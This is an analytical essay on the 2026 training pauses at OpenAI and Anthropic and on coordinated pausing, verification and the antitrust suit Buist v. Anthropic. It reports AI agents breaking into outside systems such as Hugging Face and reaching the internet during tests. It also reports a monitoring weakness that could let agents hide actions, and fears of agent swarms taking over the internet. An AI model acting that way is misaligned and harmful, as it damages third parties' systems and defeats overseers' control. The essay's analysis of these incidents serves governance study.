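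The day before OpenAI's account, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

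One restriction remained after the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and will keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that OpenAI didn't explain what those safeguards would look like.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not cover the pause, and the amount is negligible for a company that was reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar share offering.

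The new monitoring may cost more in the long run than a two-week pause, because the expense continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This expense resembles what CSET calls an installment cost, though OpenAI could stop paying it at any time.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, which would be more than a quarter of a three-month lead. The actual loss was smaller, because only some training stopped in the summer and researchers could get on with other work. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra down, and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks later. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by then the new model was using so much computing power that OpenAI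 had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The summer pause doesn't seem to have driven customers away. It may have done more harm to whichever later model the largest run was meant to produce.

The two companies probably paused during some of the same weeks, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. The overlap seems to have been luck, since neither company had announced its pause when it began. Other rivals kept going, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

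### Did one pause cause another?

OpenAI's accident influenced Anthropic more clearly than OpenAI's pause did. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its security test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. OpenAI did not announce that it had paused training until almost four weeks later.

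Anthropic's training pause probably began before that announcement too, and the company attributes it to the accidents without mentioning OpenAI's restraint. This supports the readers of the fictional Anthropic pause who thought evidence would persuade other labs better than sacrifice. One lab described a danger, and a rival stopped some of its work after checking its own models and finding the same danger.

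Roon, a popular AI commentator, suggested another cause, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Roon asking whether the pauses were a success for the letter and wishing that labs would act next time before any "absurd loss of control events". The letter may have made it easier for the companies to admit slowing down. But the accidents also prompted the letter, and OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after its own accident, so the letter can hardly have caused those restrictions.

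OpenAI paused training in September because of its own accident, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's disclosure three weeks earlier had much to do with the decision.

### How different observers reacted

Two people who had left OpenAI were partly encouraged. Helen Toner, the former board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She described pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Steven Adler, a former employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, called both companies' pauses "a good first step". He wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading labs instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

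Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought OpenAI's pause was far too small a measure, though he didn't question the company's motive. He told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that keeping humans in charge of their civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman AI immediately.

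Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing models that behave in unintended ways. He added that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who worked on safety. If Freedman is right, OpenAI's managers had a reason to pause even if they cared only about keeping their staff, because the staff cared about safety.

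eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises comments that several specialists made to The Verge. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent checks because, he said, it is "always hard to tell from the outside if a lab is sincere about pausing". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down while its rivals didn't, it could be "replaced by Anthropic". Neither he nor the public knew at the time that Anthropic had also paused some training.

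Reporters focused more on commercial motives. Axios noted that the two companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public, and that neither was really stopping. Nolan, writing for Fortune, described the companies as competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Reed Albergotti of Semafor saw it as ordinary business, writing in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) that "safety is the product" and that a company that sells unreliable products won't last. Gizmodo accused both companies of paying lip service to global safeguards while continuing their own development.

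Investors' reactions to the pauses are less well documented. Both companies were still private, so there was no public share price to show how the market responded. Before the August announcement, some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, while another told Axios that the warnings were credible. These investors were reacting to his warnings, not to any pause.

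Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies much of the industry's hardware, argued in September that labs unable to control their systems should shut down, according to a TechSpot headline. He treated a shutdown as the proper response to incompetence, whereas Michael Dickens sees it as a warning to the world.

Foreign coverage was mixed. Unlike the suspicious internet users in Yicai's report, Beijing Business Today, which drew on the state broadcaster CCTV, took the September pause at face value, as a warning about agents that overstep their limits. It did not discuss whether Chinese labs should slow down too. Experts interviewed by the Russian radio station Business FM for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI was prepared to give its competitors time, and thought publicity might be part of the reason for the pause.

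### The theory about weak finances

After the August announcement, a commenter on an online forum linked to a news report that OpenAI's losses had deepened in the second quarter while its revenue growth lagged behind Anthropic's. When someone asked what this implied, another commenter explained the theory that OpenAI was doing worse than investors expected, so it had done "something like a pause" to provide an excuse.

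Other commenters soon found problems with it. One asked why investors would care whether a company had underperformed through incompetence or prudence. The answer was that investors use current revenue to predict future revenue, and incompetence tends to last while prudence may be temporary.

Another objection was that the poor results came before the pause, so the pause couldn't explain them. Someone replied that OpenAI had been vague about when it paused, but conceded that this didn't help much, because revenue comes from models that are already on sale. The same person suggested that a company might announce pauses regularly to lower investors' expectations. But regular pauses would no longer look temporary, which would spoil the excuse. (This commenter was only describing how such theories would work, and didn't endorse them.)

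The timing rules out the simplest version of the theory. The second quarter ended on 30 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has never claimed that it was pausing by then. The pause might still have served as an excuse for weak results later in the year. But Astra went on sale within weeks and attracted more use than OpenAI could comfortably handle, so it seems unlikely that the company was hiding a disappointing model. Outsiders don't know how the largest run was going, so the pause could still have hidden problems there.

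The September pause would have been an even stranger excuse for a weak quarter. To explain it, OpenAI had to reveal that another of its models had escaped, when it was already in trouble over the earlier accidents. Investors might well worry more about a company repeatedly losing control of its products than about one quarter's results.

A shortage of computing power is a more plausible commercial motive. Pausing a training run frees chips to serve customers, so a lab that is turning subscribers away gives up less by pausing. OpenAI was turning subscribers away by September, but that autumn it also used a vast amount of computing power to have agents search its training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Customers therefore can't have received all of the spare capacity.

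### Repair, reputation or safety

The pauses alone are weak evidence of a concern for safety, because a self-interested company would probably also stop and make repairs if its models had broken into other people's computers, to avoid lawsuits, keep its customers and head off regulators. A week before OpenAI's August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they stop developing AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted to look responsible before selling shares to the public.

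Some details are harder to explain as repair alone. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold partly to gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended, which goes beyond making its computers secure. In September it stopped more work than it had in the summer, although it described the new accident as less severe. It might have become more cautious or been reacting to much heavier public scrutiny. Abandoning the training run is better evidence of concern about the model itself, though a model that keeps breaking rules would also be a poor product.

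Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. It stopped some training without seeking credit and agreed to an independent investigation of its accidents. It gave METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. But it reportedly withheld its new Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested its earlier models before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra.

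The pauses support the fairly modest claim that a leading lab can stop some of its training for a few weeks, admit it, and still launch a competitive model soon afterwards. They are a counterexample to the argument that a lab can't accept even a short delay, at least when the delay overlaps with a rival's.

The 2026 pauses are a poor guide to how people would receive a permanent shutdown. Both companies kept selling their products throughout, so neither gave up its main income. Rivals had no time to hire departing staff or take over many abandoned customers, and Moës's warning that OpenAI could be replaced is still untested. The accidents also made the reason for the pauses obvious to everyone. A lab that closed because it didn't know how to make future models safe might have no accident to point to.

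A company that closed would probably face different complaints as well. Adler, Aguirre and several reporters thought the companies that paused had done too little, but that criticism would not apply to a closure. People would be much more likely to ask whether the company had been failing, a question that hardly came up while OpenAI was launching one Astra model and preparing the next.

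## Coordinated pausing and the suspicion of collusion

OpenAI and Anthropic each lost less by pausing in the summer of 2026 because their pauses happened to overlap. Coordinated pausing would make the overlap deliberate, so a lab could stop without giving its rivals time to pass it. But competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, even if they sincerely fear the danger.

### From a failed test to a joint pause

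Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the research organisation GovAI, described the best-known scheme in a 2023 paper, *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
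4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they have reached set safety thresholds.

Motives matter less under this scheme, because a test result starts the pause, and a lab that reports a danger doesn't fall behind its rivals by doing so. But a lab that is behind could gain by failing a test, since the leader would have to stop too. Someone other than the lab should therefore repeat the test before the whole industry stops.

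Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the labs comply.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it | A lab that can stand the pressure keeps going |
| Agreement | It has agreed with other developers to pause under certain conditions | Members may cheat, and competitors are agreeing to limit their work |
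| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and any failure stops them all | The auditor needs access to every member's secrets |
| Law | The government requires the tests and the pause | Passing a law takes time, and foreign labs are outside it |

False alarms are a bigger problem when labs stop together. Suppose five labs each test one model a year, and a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing its test. A lab on its own would pause needlessly about once in 20 years. If any failure stops all five, the chance of a needless pause is about 23% each year. A joint scheme therefore needs better tests than a single lab does.

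The paper concluded that coordinated pausing was promising but faced practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

### Promising to stop if others do

A conditional pledge is simpler because a lab can make one without a shared test or an auditor. In March 2026, protesters in San Francisco demanded that the heads of leading AI labs promise to pause if every other major lab did the same.

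Signing the pledge can't leave a lab worse off, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the payoff table used earlier to compare two labs, a lab that pauses alone gets 0, and two labs that race get 1 each. If both make a binding pledge, both stop and get 3. If only one does, its condition isn't met, so it races and gets 1, as it would have anyway. But this works only if each lab can see whether the other has stopped. Otherwise, a lab in the prisoner's dilemma could sign, train in secret and get 4.

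A lab's pledge to stop if all its rivals stop proves little about its motives, because signing carries so little risk. Suppose a self-interested lab would lose 100 units of value by halting, and thinks there is a 2% chance that all its rivals will ever agree to stop. Its expected loss from signing is only 2 units, so it should sign if the goodwill is worth more than that. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, and announced his own AI company that July.

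The loss from signing the pledge rises as more labs sign. If four of five labs have signed, the fifth would start the pause by signing, so it faces the full loss of 100. Its decision would be much stronger evidence of its motives than the earlier signatures were of theirs.

Refusing to sign can also be informative, since signing requires so little at first. Lab leaders have taken different positions on a pause. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in January 2026 that he thought he would support one if every company and country joined. In its June essay, Anthropic went a little further, saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. But in November Dario Amodei called a pause undesirable without specifying who would be pausing. The writer Scott Alexander asked that Amodei endorse an indefinite pause "if and only if it included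 all relevant parties", or admit that he would oppose even that. Mowshowitz took up the request and presumes that Amodei would oppose such a pause. Amodei's stated reasons suggest the same. His fear of authoritarian states getting ahead would no longer apply if they paused too, but he would still want AI's benefits and believe it can be built safely.

Labs might be more candid in private about when they would stop. A public pledge can frighten investors or annoy officials, and a lab that is the only one to sign may look naive. A trusted intermediary could instead ask each lab confidentially who else would have to stop, for how long, and with what inspections. Suppose labs A, B and C would each stop if two others did, D would stop only if everyone did, and E would never stop. The intermediary could tell A, B and C that their conditions were compatible, and publish nothing about D and E. If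 no group of labs had compatible conditions, nobody else would need to know that any lab had been willing to stop.

This would be most useful if the labs were in an assurance game and had underestimated one another's willingness to stop. It wouldn't help them detect cheating. A court might also be unsympathetic if it later learned that competitors had been secretly exchanging views on how fast to develop their products.

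### What each lab would need to check

A lab that halts alone has to convince outsiders that its training has stopped. In a joint pause, every lab has to be convinced that all the others have stopped, including some in countries that might help their companies cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they can't trust others to do the same. The designers of inspections also have to plan for determined evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and possibly billions more on defeating the inspectors.

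Stopping large training runs wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore also restrict some research, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. The draft proposes starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages, since governments don't yet have the political will for all of it.

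Research is harder to inspect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore watch a fairly small number of computers and people. But the paper also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would make tracking the experts much less useful.

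Even good inspections may become inadequate as a pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. The follower progresses partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests. In the model, cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computers keep improving during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier.

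Suppose that when a pause begins, a cheat needs 12 months of secret work to catch up and inspectors need four months to notice, which leaves the other side eight months to respond. If the cheat's computing power doubles every year, a secret project that starts a year later needs only six months, which leaves two months to respond. A project that starts a year after that needs three months and is finished before inspectors notice. In one of Gan's own examples, the countries can sustain cooperation for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the assumptions, but the shrinking time to respond is a good reason to agree at the start on what would end a pause, or on tighter inspections as it goes on.

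### The proposals of 2026

In its June essay, Anthropic made a joint pause conditional on verification, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to help build verification tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) proposed a way to begin.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act independently to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study.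 He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

The plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing it alone.
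- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate the companies' discussions, or at least make them possible by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

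Amodei's rivals quickly endorsed the idea of pacing, but they did not publicly commit to a speed limit or a start date. Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right", as reported in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This proposal is much weaker than Amodei's because it would only delay releases.

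The evaluators have since had trouble getting the promised access. After Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz praised labs for letting evaluators in but wrote that evaluators weren't getting everything an employee would see, partly because labs wanted to protect their intellectual property. This problem would be worse in a joint pause with a shared auditor, who would know several competitors' secrets.

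### How others read the plan

Some people saw the September essay as publicity. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that it was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share offering, but takes Amodei at his word. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, which would be a good objection whatever Amodei's motive.

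Others saw an attempt at regulatory capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that expensive rules would crush new companies while Anthropic could afford them. The article also questioned the evaluators' independence. It linked one, METR, to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works at the company, and reported that Anthropic was paying another, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) made a similar complaint about the company's ties to the AI safety movement. Rivals would find even honest evaluators more convincing if Anthropic neither chose nor paid them.

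Whether pacing protects the leader depends on which labs the rules cover. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and a speed limit makes both progress at half their normal rate. The follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's current position, and the leader will have advanced by then. If the limit applies only to the leader, the follower catches up in 12 months. Amodei wants regulation to cover all frontier companies in the United States, which is closer to the first rule. He has a good safety reason, since an exempt company could take over the dangerous work, but the critics are right that it would help Anthropic stay ahead.

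President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answered with the economist George Stigler's argument, made half a century earlier, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's argument supports the suspicion that the companies wanted rules that would suit them, but it doesn't show that the danger is a hoax, because a company can profit from rules against a real danger.

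Chinese state media claimed that the call to slow down was a response to Chinese competition. China Daily compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made this reading easy by asking the United States, in his essay, both to slow down and to increase its lead over China through chip controls and measures against copying American models. His worry about authoritarian states could be sincere and still give Beijing little reason to join.

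The New Indian Express related this problem to a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In the model's Trust scenario, both countries would like to pause but each fears that the other won't, much as in the assurance game. In its Subversion scenario, the leader pauses and the follower uses the time to catch up. The newspaper thought Amodei assumed Subversion in his essay and tried to solve it by restricting China's chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower starts to see a catastrophe as worse, and restricting its chips doesn't achieve that. The newspaper therefore thought the United States should share much more evidence of danger with China, and that Amodei had spent only one sentence on sharing data about accidents.

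The newspaper also doubted that anyone could verify a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei modelled this limit on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped the two countries' missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. This objection is strongest for China, because evaluators inside an American lab wouldn't have to judge from outside.

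### What Amodei answered

Amodei had expected some of these accusations. In the September essay he noted that people had long accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. His more substantial answer was the legislation he proposed in November. He wanted a federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, and he wrote that a company that obeyed it should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

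A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite, a federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. So these terms are decent evidence against the crudest version of the capture theory. The complaint about new companies still stands, because they would also have to pay for the audits.

The November essay came out more than a week after Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. By then Amodei no longer needed publicity to launch the offering, though he still had an interest in the share price. He continued to support export controls on China, but he also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

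### Why a joint pause can look like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually by raising prices or limiting what they sell. Suppose two labs each earn 100 a year from customers and spend 40 on training their next models, mainly to keep those customers from switching. Each makes a profit of 60. If only one lab stops training and most of its customers leave, its revenue might fall to 20. If both stop, customers have no reason to switch, so each lab still earns 100 and saves the 40.

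In this example, stopping together is more profitable than racing, so a joint pause is no evidence that the labs care about safety. Customers pay as much as before and don't get better models. Real labs would lose more by pausing, because new models also attract new customers, and investors have paid for growth. Observers could look at what the labs did with the savings, and whether safety results or market conditions decided when they resumed.

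In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as direct limits on prices or output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. Holland & Knight warned that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing laws to protect joint research offer only partial protection.

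Safety is a weaker defence against an antitrust claim than people might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose rules prevented members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. But the engineers' rule covered nearly all of their work, while labs could limit a pause to models that had failed a specific test. Competitors are also often allowed to set technical safety standards. A narrow pause with a clear end would probably have a better chance in court than a general agreement to slow down.

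### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and an order for the companies to stop.

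Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press coverage, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They described the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. They also cited the July employee letter as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

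The plaintiffs used Amodei's request for a waiver in their case against him, arguing that it showed the companies knew the coordination was legally risky. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety assurances. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs presented this as evidence that the companies had gone ahead deliberately.

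CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing with one another that it is too dangerous to compete. They don't object to a company that slows down by itself, or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The suit doesn't claim that the companies invented the danger. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety.

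The public statements seem weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman and Musk endorsed a general idea, and Musk said that research was unlikely to slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training that summer, but each had had accidents that explain its pause without any deal. The weeks of private work that Lehane confirmed could matter more. The plaintiffs have little to complain about if the companies discussed how to stop agents from escaping, but they have a much stronger case if the companies discussed when to train or release models.

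The suit also shows a problem with conditional pledges. When one lab promises to stop if its rivals do, and a rival publicly makes the same promise, the exchange looks very much like an offer and an acceptance. Labs can make a joint halt more believable by publishing their proposals and the replies, but they would also give a future plaintiff evidence. Even an invitation that nobody accepts carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated invitations to collude as unlawful.

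A lab that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, but if it first gets those rivals to promise that they will stop too, all of them may face a lawsuit. The plaintiffs answer that each company should take responsibility for its own products. In the two games described earlier, however, leaving every lab to decide for itself can keep them all racing.

A legally required pause, the last of Alaga and Schuett's versions, avoids most of this conflict and would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. But it would be hard to persuade a government to impose one.

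### The suit, the waiver and the agreement in December 2026

The suit was still at an early stage. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

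The companies had no waiver either, though they had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, also opposed special treatment for AI, so the scepticism was bipartisan. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

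Officials were more open to giving guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, invited the labs to bring him specific concerns, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Companies had lacked general guidance on working with competitors since the government withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

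A 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks is a possible template for guidance for AI labs. By analogy, labs could probably warn one another about a dangerous model behaviour without much legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether labs could coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, although a court might find it persuasive.

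The closest thing to a joint agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

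None of these commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's outside auditors and regular meetings could still help with a later pause. But when he signed it, Trump described AI as a contest with China that would probably have no second place.

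At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a speed limit on self-improving AI. The delay of at least six weeks that he announced for Anthropic's next model was the company's own decision, which is the kind of slowdown the Buist plaintiffs accept.
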